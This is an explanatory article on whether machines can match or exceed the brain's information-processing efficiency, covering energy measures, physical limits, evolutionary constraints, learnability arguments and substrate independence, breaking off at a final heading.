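# Can machines match or exceed the brain's efficiency at processing information?

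## What does it mean for a brain or a machine to process information efficiently?

Information processing efficiency is how much useful information processing a system does per unit of a resource, such as energy, time, volume or training data. Brains and machines rank differently depending on which resource is measured. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip of the kind that runs a modern artificial intelligence (AI) system draws hundreds. Some people take this as proof that the brain is far more efficient, while others answer that the chip may serve dozens of users in the time a person takes to answer one. Much of this disagreement is about how to count the work done and the resources used.

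### Neurons and chips

The brain processes information with neurons, cells that specialise in signalling. A neuron receives input from other neurons. When that input pushes its voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon branches and ends at many synapses, the junctions between neurons. At most synapses, an arriving spike triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A synaptic operation is one spike arriving at one synapse and acting on the receiving neuron. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

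*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired hardware, reports that the brain has 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and that each neuron produces an average of 0.7 spikes per second. Every estimate that uses the synapse count carries its tenfold uncertainty. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its resting energy, according to *Neuroscience of Behavior*. Most of that energy maintains the differences in electric charge and ion concentration that spikes and synapses depend on, whether or not the person is active.

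A digital chip consists of transistors, tiny electrical switches wired together into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers. An ordinary processor works through a varied list of instructions. An accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and it performs the same simple step on thousands of numbers at once. Each artificial neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The step the accelerator repeats is one multiplication plus one addition to the running sum, called a multiply-accumulate.

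Many comparisons equate one multiply-accumulate with one synaptic operation, because a weight does for an artificial neuron roughly what a synapse's strength does for a real one. Olin-Ammentorp does the same but admits that this is reductive, because a real synapse releases its chemical partly at random and spread out over time, and multiplying two numbers captures neither property.

### Efficiency as a ratio

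A watt is one joule per second, so a figure in watts measures how fast a system uses energy but not how much work it does with that energy. Olin-Ammentorp therefore objects to comparing the brain's 20 watts with a chip's hundreds on wattage alone. Comparing efficiency requires dividing the energy used by the work done, and work can be counted in several ways.

Operations per joule is the easiest measure of efficiency to calculate. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.7 spikes per second, the brain performs 0.7 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. Dividing by the brain's power use of 20 joules per second gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, so a machine would need at least a few trillion to match the brain on this measure. Most of the 170 accelerators in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp uses fall short of the lower figure, though some that work with low-precision 4-bit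 or 8-bit numbers approach or pass it. However, Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, warns that such comparisons are not like for like, because operations on different systems need not accomplish the same amount.

Bits per joule measures information handled per unit of energy, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Bits stored, transmitted and learned are different quantities. Tasks per joule is closest to what most people mean by efficiency, but it isn't constant even for a brain. In a preprint, *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) tracked glucose inside the neurons of mice performing a task and found that the neurons used significantly less fuel per task after the mice had learned it. The efficiency a machine has to match therefore depends on how practised the brain is at the task.

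Delay, the time from a question to its answer, trades off against energy. To produce text, an accelerator must fetch the model's weights from memory, which uses most of the energy when it serves a single request. Operators therefore run many requests through the model in a batch, so that all of them share one reading of the weights. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token (a word or part of a word) as (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy of moving the weights and m is the energy each request adds. A lone request uses m + k. In a large batch each request uses little more than m, but every user waits longer for the next token. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) got 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule from one data-centre chip with 64 requests in the batch as with one. A brain cannot batch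 questions from many people. Matching its efficiency is therefore harder for a machine that must answer one question promptly than for one whose energy use is averaged over a large batch.

Volume matters for anything that has to fit inside a skull or a robot, and here memory is the sticking point. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the synapse count by an estimated 4.7 bits per synapse and arrives at 59 to 590 terabytes for the brain, an organ of somewhat more than a litre. The roomiest accelerator in the survey holds 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less. (The brain's figure is a capacity. Nobody knows how much of it a person fills.)

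Ranking brains and machines by how much data they need to learn gives yet another order. Sandberg mentions a program that learned to complete analogies in 85 minutes, years faster than a child, but it used 1.6 billion snippets of text. A child would have to hear five snippets a second, day and night, for ten years to take in as many.

### Where to draw the boundary

Even with an agreed measure of efficiency, the result depends on which equipment's energy use is counted. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two estimates for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. The narrow estimate, 0.10 watt-hours, counts only working accelerators in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. The broad estimate is 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for accelerators across the whole fleet, 0.06 for the host computers' processors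 and memory, 0.02 for idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and 0.02 for cooling and other overhead. Even the broad estimate excludes training, the user's own device and networks outside Google. The paper also cites two outside methods whose estimates for the same model differ sixfold.

Biology poses the same difficulty. Olin-Ammentorp counts 20 watts for a person using language but 100 watts, the whole body's power, for learning, because the body gathers the experience. One could argue for counting the whole body in both cases, since a brain can't compute without a heart and lungs. One could also count only the extra power that a task requires. According to *Rest to Promote Learning*, a brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than a brain at rest, so the extra power might be about one watt. Physiologists disagree about whether mental effort uses any energy beyond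 the baseline. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes one camp that says it does not, citing stable blood glucose, and sides with another that says it does, citing falling glucose in particular brain regions of animals and raised activity in human brain scans.

Suppose that, with thirty seconds of thought, a person could answer the median Gemini prompt as well as Gemini does. The thirty seconds is hypothetical, but the rates are the ones given above.

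| What the count includes | Energy for one answer |
|---|---|
| Brain, extra cost over rest (about 1 W) | 30 J |
| Gemini, narrow count | 360 J |
| Whole brain (20 W) | 600 J |
| Gemini, broad count | 860 J |
| Whole body (100 W) | 3,000 J |

The whole brain uses more energy than the machine on the narrow count of the machine's energy, but less on the broad count. If we include the energy used by the person's whole body, the machine uses less on either count, whereas if we include only the extra energy the person spends on the task, the person uses less. The fair comparison depends on its purpose. People eat whether or not anyone asks them a question, so counting only the extra energy suits someone deciding whom to ask this afternoon. A comparison of two ways of getting thinking done over a lifetime should include the person's whole body and use the broad count for the machine.

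What counts as performing "equally well" matters as much as the boundary, because the resources used per answer mean little until the task and the standard for success are fixed. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested a range of models small enough to run on a personal computer. For about 99% of everyday chat questions about architecture and engineering, at least one of the models succeeded, compared with about 41% of hard reasoning questions in the same field. The standards also differed. A chat answer counted as a success if another AI model rated it at least as good as a larger model's, while the reasoning questions had reference answers.

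### Proposals for a single score

Several recent papers combine task performance and energy use in one number. The most practical is the intelligence per watt of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which is the share of queries a model answers correctly divided by the chip's average power while it answers. They tested more than 20 models on eight accelerators with about a million queries. Between 2023 and 2025, the best combination of small model and local chip went from 23.2% correct to 71.3%, and its intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold. Their figures imply that average power fell from about 290 watts to about 170, so better models account for a factor of about 3 and lower-power chips for a factor of 1.7.

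The corresponding gain per joule was 18-fold. It is larger than the gain per watt because newer chips finish sooner as well as drawing less power, and a score per watt doesn't account for speed. A score per watt also makes devices that draw very little power look more efficient than they are, so a phone chip at about 12 watts scored some seven times higher than workstation GPUs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore report both ratios. Their energy figures cover only the accelerator, and most of their queries are single text questions with no follow-up.

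*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) inverts the ratio and takes a theoretical approach. It divides power by an agent's intelligence I, a weighted sum of the agent's scores on a list of tasks, I = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …. To derive a lower bound from physics, Perrier assumes that I can be at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, those that erase or merge information. Perrier's reason is that planning means comparing imagined futures and overwriting the ones the agent rejects. The bound depends almost entirely on this assumption. A machine that planned well while erasing almost nothing would violate it, and reversible computing, which is computing without erasing information, aims to build such a machine. Perrier concedes that the generality of the approach is unclear. The paper contains no measurements, and its ranking of brain-inspired chips above GPUs and GPUs above ordinary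 processors follows from assumed overheads. It also doesn't offer a way to choose the tasks and weights, on which any actual score would depend.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, prefer two scores, both in bits per joule. The learning score measures how many new bits about the structure of its environment an agent retains per joule. The control score measures how many bits' worth of distinguishable outcomes its actions could bring about per joule. They are strict about the system boundary, which determines whose energy use is counted. Suppose a machine copies n bits into a block of blank memory, all zeros, by reversible steps. In the ideal slow limit the copying releases almost no heat, so the bits gained per joule grow without limit. This happens only if the boundary leaves out the energy used to blank the memory beforehand.

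Takahashi and Hayashi's worked example compares two language models of different sizes. On a test text of a billion tokens, the larger model saves 0.45 bits per token, or 4.5 × 10⁸ bits in total. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the result is about 0.1 bits per joule. A test text twice as long would double this result without changing either model, which is the kind of dependence they mean when they call such numbers relative to a benchmark. The learning score does not guarantee success at any goal, and the control score measures what an agent could do, not what it does.

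None of these papers applies its measure to a human brain. Perrier assumes that the brain is more efficient than machines by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), as do Takahashi and Hayashi, though their measures ought to test this sort of claim. Olin-Ammentorp compares energy per word and finds machines more efficient.

### A thousand numbers and one face

Sandberg gives an example of how widely an efficiency ranking can vary. A computer sums a list of a thousand numbers in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour. The brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. If the processor draws 100 watts for ten microseconds, it uses a thousandth of a joule, about seventy million times less.

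In that hour, at the rate worked out earlier, the brain performs at least 2.5 × 10¹⁷ synaptic operations, or 250 trillion for every number on the list. It is comparable to most accelerators in operations per joule, but it completes very few sums per joule. Sandberg attributes this to people representing numbers in a redundant, slow form and taking seconds over each deliberate step, whereas the computer uses a compact code and acts on it directly. He has no doubt that living neurons could be connected into a fast adding circuit. The handicap comes from how human thought is organised, so it is weak evidence about what the cells can do.

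If the same person recognizes her sister in a photograph in half a second, her brain spends 10 joules, about 7,000 times less than on the sum. The processor has a built-in instruction for addition but not for recognizing faces, so it must run the image through an artificial neural network. That takes millions or billions of multiply-accumulates, compared with a thousand additions for the sum. The machine may still use less energy on clean passport photographs, while the person may do better with a bad angle and twenty years of ageing. Comparing them requires measuring each task, and the factor of seventy million doesn't help predict the result.

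### What physics allows, what engineers could build, what machines do now

Arguments about brains and machines also go wrong when they confuse three questions. The first is what the laws of physics permit, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. This is what "in principle" means here. The second is what known engineering could achieve. The third is what machines achieve in 2026.

In a 2015 passage that Sandberg quotes, the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about a trillion times the 10 watts he allowed the brain. If efficiency doubled every three years, closing the gap would take forty doublings, or 120 years. Krauss called this a simple physics thought experiment, but his estimates do not depend on any physical limit to efficiency. The 10 terawatts figure depends on the hardware of 2015 and a guess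 about how much computing a mind requires, which Sandberg finds higher than most. The 120 years is a forecast of engineering progress, and it would fall to 63 years with the doubling time of 1.57 years that Sandberg cites.

The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit must release. Takahashi and Hayashi treat the efficiency it implies as a conceptual yardstick far beyond current hardware, and keep it separate from the comparisons between real systems for which they designed their scores. The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can do what people do on 20 watts. Sandberg takes this only as proof that such a system is possible, since other systems might do the same mental tasks with far less energy, or far more.

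## Does any law of physics make the human brain a ceiling?

The case that human brain power is not a physical maximum can be laid out in four steps:

1. How much information a brain can process depends on physical quantities such as its size, the speed of its signals and its energy supply.
2. Evolution and the chemistry of living cells set the values that these quantities have in humans.
3. No constant of nature, such as the speed of light or Planck's constant, fixes them at those values or rules out better ones.
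4. So some other arrangement of matter could process more information than a human brain does.

The best-known claim that physics does not make the human brain a ceiling comes from a 2014 article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" so as to compute in more advanced ways than human brains do. They introduced this with a broader claim, that there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved. That is wrong as stated, because physics limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute, but the claim about brains still holds because those limits vastly exceed what any brain can do.

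In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers allowed that physics and the theory of computation may limit intelligence, but he saw little reason to think that human cognition comes close to the limit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect that humans are far below that limit. Humans were the first species able to found a technological civilisation, so they are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to do it.

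All of these writers draw conclusions about intelligence from claims about processing power. Tegmark makes the link explicit in a Guardian interview quoted by MIT News, where he describes intelligence as a kind of information processing carried out by moving particles. Someone who rejects that description can still accept the four steps, but only as a claim about processing.

The argument's weak point is its inference that because evolution happened to set these values, they could be better. Evolution sometimes reaches a physical limit. Rod cells in the human retina, for example, respond to single photons, the least light any detector can register. The eye's history is as accidental as the brain's, so an accidental origin doesn't prove that there is room for improvement. Bostrom's point about timing supports the inference, but more for intelligence than for energy. Human intelligence is recent,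 whereas natural selection has favoured nerve cells that waste less fuel for more than half a billion years, in every animal that has them. One would therefore expect it to have come closer to the limit on energy efficiency.

### What an evolved brain has to put up with

A better reason to think the brain falls short of what physics permits is that it was built under restrictions. Sandberg names three: biology can use only what cells with a particular metabolism can make, organisms have to build themselves from the inside, and they have to solve the problems of their environment.

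A neuron must keep itself alive while it computes, making its own proteins and repairing its own membrane. No cell can make a copper wire, so a spike travels as ions flow through one stretch of membrane after another, which is far slower than a voltage travelling along metal.

Self-assembly is a severe restriction on the brain's design, because a brain grows from a sheet of cells in an embryo and has to keep the animal alive at every stage from birth onwards. Each generation's brain also has to work well enough for the animal to reproduce. If a better layout could arise only through several worse ones, the animals with the worse ones would leave fewer descendants, and the better layout would probably never appear. Engineers don't have to improve a design step by step, because they can scrap it and start again.

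Food also limits how active the brain can be. The brain's twenty watts come to about 410 kilocalories a day, which human ancestors had to find in bad seasons as well as good ones. Sandberg cites an estimate that if neurons averaged more than 3.1 spikes per second, the brain would need more energy than it normally uses. He adds that it has enough energy for only about 1% of its neurons to fire at once, so it probably represents things by the activity of a few neurons at a time. The same daily energy is about half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and a machine's owner can buy a thousand times as much.

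Heat is a related problem. Sandberg calls the brain's cooling relatively tight, because 750 to 1,000 millilitres of blood per minute must carry away 20 watts, and that blood arrives already at body temperature. Warming a millilitre of blood by one degree takes nearly 4 joules, so the blood leaves 0.3 to 0.4 degrees warmer. A brain that drew 200 watts, less than many AI accelerators draw, would warm the same flow by 3 to 4 degrees, enough for a dangerous fever. A chip can run hotter than brain tissue can, and its designers can pump cold water past it.

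Finally, a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and most of the brain's growth happens after birth. A caesarean section bypasses the pelvis, so this restriction has little to do with the physics of computing.

Machines have limits of their own, such as the cost of factories and the difficulty of moving data in and out of memory. These differ from the brain's limits, and there is no reason the two sets should lead to the same maximum efficiency.

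### The trouble with larger brains

Some writers argue that human brains are near a physical limit. The journalist Douglas Fox made this case in *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 article in Scientific American. A brain could gain power by growing, adding connections, sending signals faster or packing in smaller neurons, but Fox describes how each change uses more energy, takes up more space or reduces reliability.

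A rough calculation shows why a larger brain needs disproportionately more wiring space to keep its signals from arriving later. Suppose a brain doubles in volume and keeps the same density of neurons. Every distance in it grows by a factor of the cube root of two, or about 26%, so the long axons must conduct 26% faster to avoid a delay. In axons with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so each one must also be 26% thicker, which makes its cross-section about 59% larger. With the added length, each axon takes up twice the space. There are also twice as many of them, so the long-distance wiring needs four times the space in a brain only twice as large. Making room for it pushes everything further apart again. Large brains instead accept some slowing of signals and some loss of long connections.

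Shrinking the parts also fails, because very thin axons can fire without any input. Heat sometimes makes ion channels, the tiny gates in a neuron's membrane, open at random. One stray opening makes no difference in a thick axon, but it can set off a spike in a very thin one.

In *Evolution of the Human Brain* (2014), the neuroscientist Michel Hofman argued that a brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the volume of a modern human brain, and becomes less efficient beyond that. If Hofman is right, humans are below the ceiling even for brains made of neurons. However, he extrapolated his figure from how mammal brains scale, and nobody has a brain of that size to test.

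The physical limits in Fox's and Hofman's arguments come from the properties of neurons: how a nerve fibre's speed depends on its thickness, how noisy an ion channel is, and how much fuel a spike needs. Other materials have different properties. An optical fibre carries signals at about two-thirds of the speed of light however thin it is, so a machine that doubled in volume would not need thicker fibres to keep up. According to Bostrom, if a signal has to reach any part of a system and return within ten milliseconds, a system made of neurons can be no larger than about 110 litres, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. Fox himself points out that chip engineers can switch to a new kind of component, whereas evolution has to keep using parts that are hundreds of millions of years old.

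The same trade-off applies to machines. Long wires on a chip use energy and add delay, and bigger machines have to do more of their work locally. But the numbers are so different that we can't infer the size at which a machine should stop growing from the size at which a brain should.

### The ceilings that physics does set

Two limits apply to anything that computes, whatever it is made of. One is the speed of light. A signal needs at least a third of a nanosecond to travel ten centimetres, and at least 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter. A very large machine can therefore do a great deal of work in parallel, but its distant parts cannot respond to each other quickly.

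The other limit, from quantum mechanics, is on how fast anything can change. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Here E is measured from the system's lowest possible energy, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Turning a 0 into a 1 is such a change, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second. Splitting the work among N processors doesn't raise this maximum, because each has E/N of the energy and runs N times more slowly.

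Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this bound to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. To get the highest possible figure, he counted all the energy that Einstein's formula assigns to its mass:

E = mc² = 1 kg × (2.998 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules

2E/πħ ≈ (1.80 × 10¹⁷) / (3.31 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

For a brain of 1.4 kilograms, the bound is 7.6 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. By the estimate given earlier, the brain performs at most 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, which is below the bound by a factor of about 10³⁶. Even if each synaptic operation is worth a million elementary ones, the factor is still 10³⁰. Today's accelerators are also far below the bound, so it cannot be used to rank them against brains.

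The Margolus-Levitin bound, which limits how fast a system with a given energy can change state, doesn't explain why neurons are slow, even if we count only the energy that biology works with. Sandberg puts the energy from one molecule of ATP, the fuel of cells, at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A system with just that much energy could change state up to 6 × 10¹⁴ times per second, while a synapse receives about one spike per second.

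Lloyd's figure has no practical meaning for engineering, and he gives most of the reasons himself. In a real computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles and does no computing. Using that energy to compute would mean turning the laptop into radiation and plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and then controlling every particle so that it carried out the program. The laptop would also have to correct errors, which means getting rid of bits. It can radiate bits away only through its surface, so it could tolerate an error in no more than about one operation in ten billion. Even at that rate, removing the errors would take an energy flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

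He also gives a figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and operated on it 10¹⁵ times per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second, without an explosion. Nobody knows how to build that machine either, and reading out a memory with one bit for each of 10²³ atoms would take thousands of years at a trillion bits per second. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005), finds that gravity lowers the limit for the one-litre laptop by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for sequential computation. The limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second for ordinary matter computing in parallel is unchanged.

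In this bound, E is the energy the computer contains, which it does not have to use up. Dividing 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ by the laptop's energy therefore gives operations per second for each joule present, not operations for each joule spent. The Landauer limit, however, concerns energy spent.

### More power is not more efficiency

The four-step argument shows that a human brain is not the most powerful information processor that physics permits, but it does not show that a machine could be more efficient. Ten people can process more information than one person, but they use ten times the energy. A machine could likewise exceed the brain by being larger and using more energy, without processing more information per joule. The Independent article claims only that more advanced computations are possible and does not address how much energy they would use.

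The same argument could be made for efficiency, since the energy a brain uses per operation also depends on cells and their chemistry, and no constant of nature fixes it at its present value. But the brain might still use close to the least energy that its kind of operation requires, just as the rod cell can detect close to the least light possible. Only measurement can show how much room for improvement is left.

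The argument also doesn't show that more processing brings proportionally more intelligence. Chess, for example, can have diminishing returns. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every possibility has to examine about 35 times as many positions to look one move further ahead. Ten times the computing power isn't enough to look even one move further. Better programs do much better by skipping most of the possibilities, but their gain comes from the method as well as the hardware.

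In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person can do, but no one concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly also thinks that no mind can be best at everything, because design always involves trade-offs. He suggests that intelligence has a limit, as every other physical quantity does, and asks what evidence there is that this limit lies above the human level.

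A machine that did better than people at every mental task they care about would naturally be called smarter, even without a single scale of intelligence, so Kelly's objection about many kinds of ability is weaker than it seems. The trade-offs between abilities are a more serious objection, but they are most limiting when resources are fixed. Someone who can add energy and volume can improve several abilities together. Trade-offs therefore weaken claims about efficiency more than claims about capability.

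The physical argument doesn't show how far the benefits of more processing power extend. Processing power could keep rising while its benefits level off just above the human range. This didn't happen in chess and Go, where the best programs went well past the best players. The ceiling is harder to locate for abilities such as judging character or choosing a research problem, partly because people don't agree on how to score them. People also differ a good deal in most abilities, so the limit is at least above the human average.

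### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

A more technical objection concerns the difficulty of finding the right program, not the laws of physics. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating human-like cognition by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation and that a machine could have it in principle, but they dispute that engineers will inevitably succeed in practice.

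They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations paired with things people do in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is very low. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000 in some situation, a random guess is right 1% of the time, and her program only has to beat 1% by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. Her method also doesn't have to work every time.

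The proof links her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given inputs paired with yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either some small, fast program predicts every answer or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. Earlier work by Shuichi Hirahara showed that this puzzle is intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the pairs from the puzzle, as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the program it produced on fresh pairs. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts never did, there almost certainly isn't one. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the fast learning method cannot exist. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be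 at best a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas.) The pairs in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, but human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves, and the images people see contain edges, surfaces and objects. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well but fail on the puzzle's pairs, in which case there would be no contradiction.

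To show that the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. The same reasoning would make that task intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The proof does show, he argues, that no efficient method can learn every pattern, but computer scientists have known this in some form since the 1980s.

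This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues say that giving Dr. Ingenia perfect data yields a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that copes with patterns no human would produce, so the bound doesn't carry over. Intractability results also describe how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, not how much is required at any particular size, such as that of the situations people face. Van Rooij and Guest were still relying on the proof in 2026.

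Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human-like cognition. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and deal with inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method good at some patterns and bad at others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to natural images. It remains an open question whether an equally suitable structure exists for human behaviour in general, and whether anyone would find it.

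Children learn human behaviour from several years of experience, so some physical system can learn it without astronomical resources. But they start with a nervous system that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and an engineer would need an equivalent starting point. The brain itself is one possible source. Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do, but Chalmers also considers copying a brain's structure in detail, which would replace much of the learning with measurement. That approach assumes that a copy not made of neurons would still do what the brain does.

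## Can the same information processing run on a different material?

Substrate independence is the thesis that a computation or mental capacity does not depend on the particular material that carries it out. It covers three claims that need separate evidence: that many materials can carry out the same computation, that many can produce intelligent behaviour, and that many can support consciousness. The third claim does not matter for efficiency, because a machine that did the same work with the same resources would be equally efficient whether or not it felt anything.

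### One machine that can imitate the others

The case for substrate independence begins with Alan Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers*. Turing imagined a machine that reads a strip of tape one square at a time. A table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on the symbol it reads and its current state. Different tables could make it add numbers or sort names.

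Turing then showed how to write any such table as a string of symbols. A universal machine can read the string from its own tape, look up the rule that applies, carry it out and go on to the next. With the right string, it can compute anything the other machines can. The tables are defined only in terms of symbols and states, so the symbols can be ink marks, voltages or the positions of cogwheels, as long as the machine can tell them apart and change them according to the rules.

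Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, applied this to the brain. He concluded that the use of electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance", although some people thought it significant that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. His reasons were that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the 1830s, would have computed with metal wheels, and that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. He added that electricity is usually used where signals have to be fast.

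In practice, speed matters. Babbage expected his engine to take about a minute to multiply two fifty-digit numbers. A small language model with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications for each token, so the engine would need 1,900 years per token at that rate. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta similarly argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that nobody could build a Babbage machine big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

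Turing's result applies to processes that consist of definite steps on distinguishable symbols, or that such steps can approximate as closely as the task requires. His imaginary machine has unlimited tape and time and needs no power supply. The result therefore supports the claim that the same computation can run on different materials, but it doesn't establish how much time, memory or energy the computation would need on any of them.

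### From hungry molluscs to silicon

In the 1950s, several philosophers held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all have states such as hunger. An octopus could never be hungry if hunger were a particular state of a human brain.

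Putnam's alternative became known as functionalism. It defines a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, which other states it leads to and what behaviour it produces. On this view, hunger is whatever state results from a lack of food and makes an animal look for some. Putnam described these roles with a table much like Turing's, except that its rules could give the probabilities of the next state. He assumed that a mental state is nothing more than its role and that such a table can describe that role.

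Multiple realizability is the philosophical term for the ability of differently built systems to perform the same function. Vision is a standard example. Humans and octopuses both see with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor lived more than half a billion years ago and had at most very simple eyes. In a human eye, light passes through a layer of nerve fibres before it reaches the receptors, and those fibres leave the eye at a blind spot. An octopus has its receptors in front of the nerve fibres and has no blind spot. Light lowers the voltage in human receptors but raises it in octopus receptors.

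The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that human and octopus vision qualifies as an example. They require two systems to do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways, and they argue that these two don't. Even if they do, both use neurons, so the example supports only the claim that different wiring can do the same job. Extending that claim to silicon requires a further assumption.

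The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that the brain's computations are medium-independent, as Morse code is. Morse code needs only a difference between long and short, so a lamp, a whistle or a pencil will do. Mousetraps are not medium-independent, because although there are many kinds, they all need parts rigid enough to hold a mouse. As evidence for his view of the brain, Piccinini cites artificial neural networks that successfully model the visual system. Chirimuuta replies that such networks leave out most of what neurons do, and that a model's usefulness doesn't prove that the brain runs the model's program.

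The claim about intelligent behaviour has more direct support, at least for particular tasks. Silicon chips play chess and label photographs, tasks that once required a brain. Each example shows only that silicon can support one ability, so together they don't establish that it can produce the whole range of human behaviour.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip receives the same signals as the neuron it replaces and sends the same signals at the same moments, so the neighbouring neurons carry on as before and the person behaves as before. If no replacement changes anything outside the replaced cell, the person will still behave the same after all 86 billion neurons have been replaced.

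A chip can replace a neuron only if it reproduces everything the neuron does that affects its neighbours, quickly enough and without small errors building up. Much of what a neuron does is chemical. The philosopher Rosa Cao, whose work Chirimuuta draws on, stresses that each neuron has many chemical sensors. The online essay *Is the mind a program?* quotes Cao on ATP, which does more in the brain than supply energy. Outside the cell, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spikes and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. A chip running on electricity uses no ATP, so its neighbours would receive less adenosine unless engineers gave the chip a supply.

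The thought experiment does not show that such chips are possible. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia (the brain's supporting cells) and the like to have the required organisation.

However, some of these difficulties come from replacing the brain gradually. A half-replaced brain needs real adenosine because its remaining neurons respond to it, but a brain made entirely of chips could use a stored number instead. A machine built from scratch would skip the stage where silicon and living cells have to exchange molecules.

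The thought experiment also leaves out energy. Each neuron's share of the brain's 20 watts is about a quarter of a nanowatt. If every replacement chip behaved perfectly but drew a microwatt, the finished brain would use 86 kilowatts. It would function like the original but use more than 4,000 times the power, and it would need industrial cooling.

### Could the brain do something no computer can?

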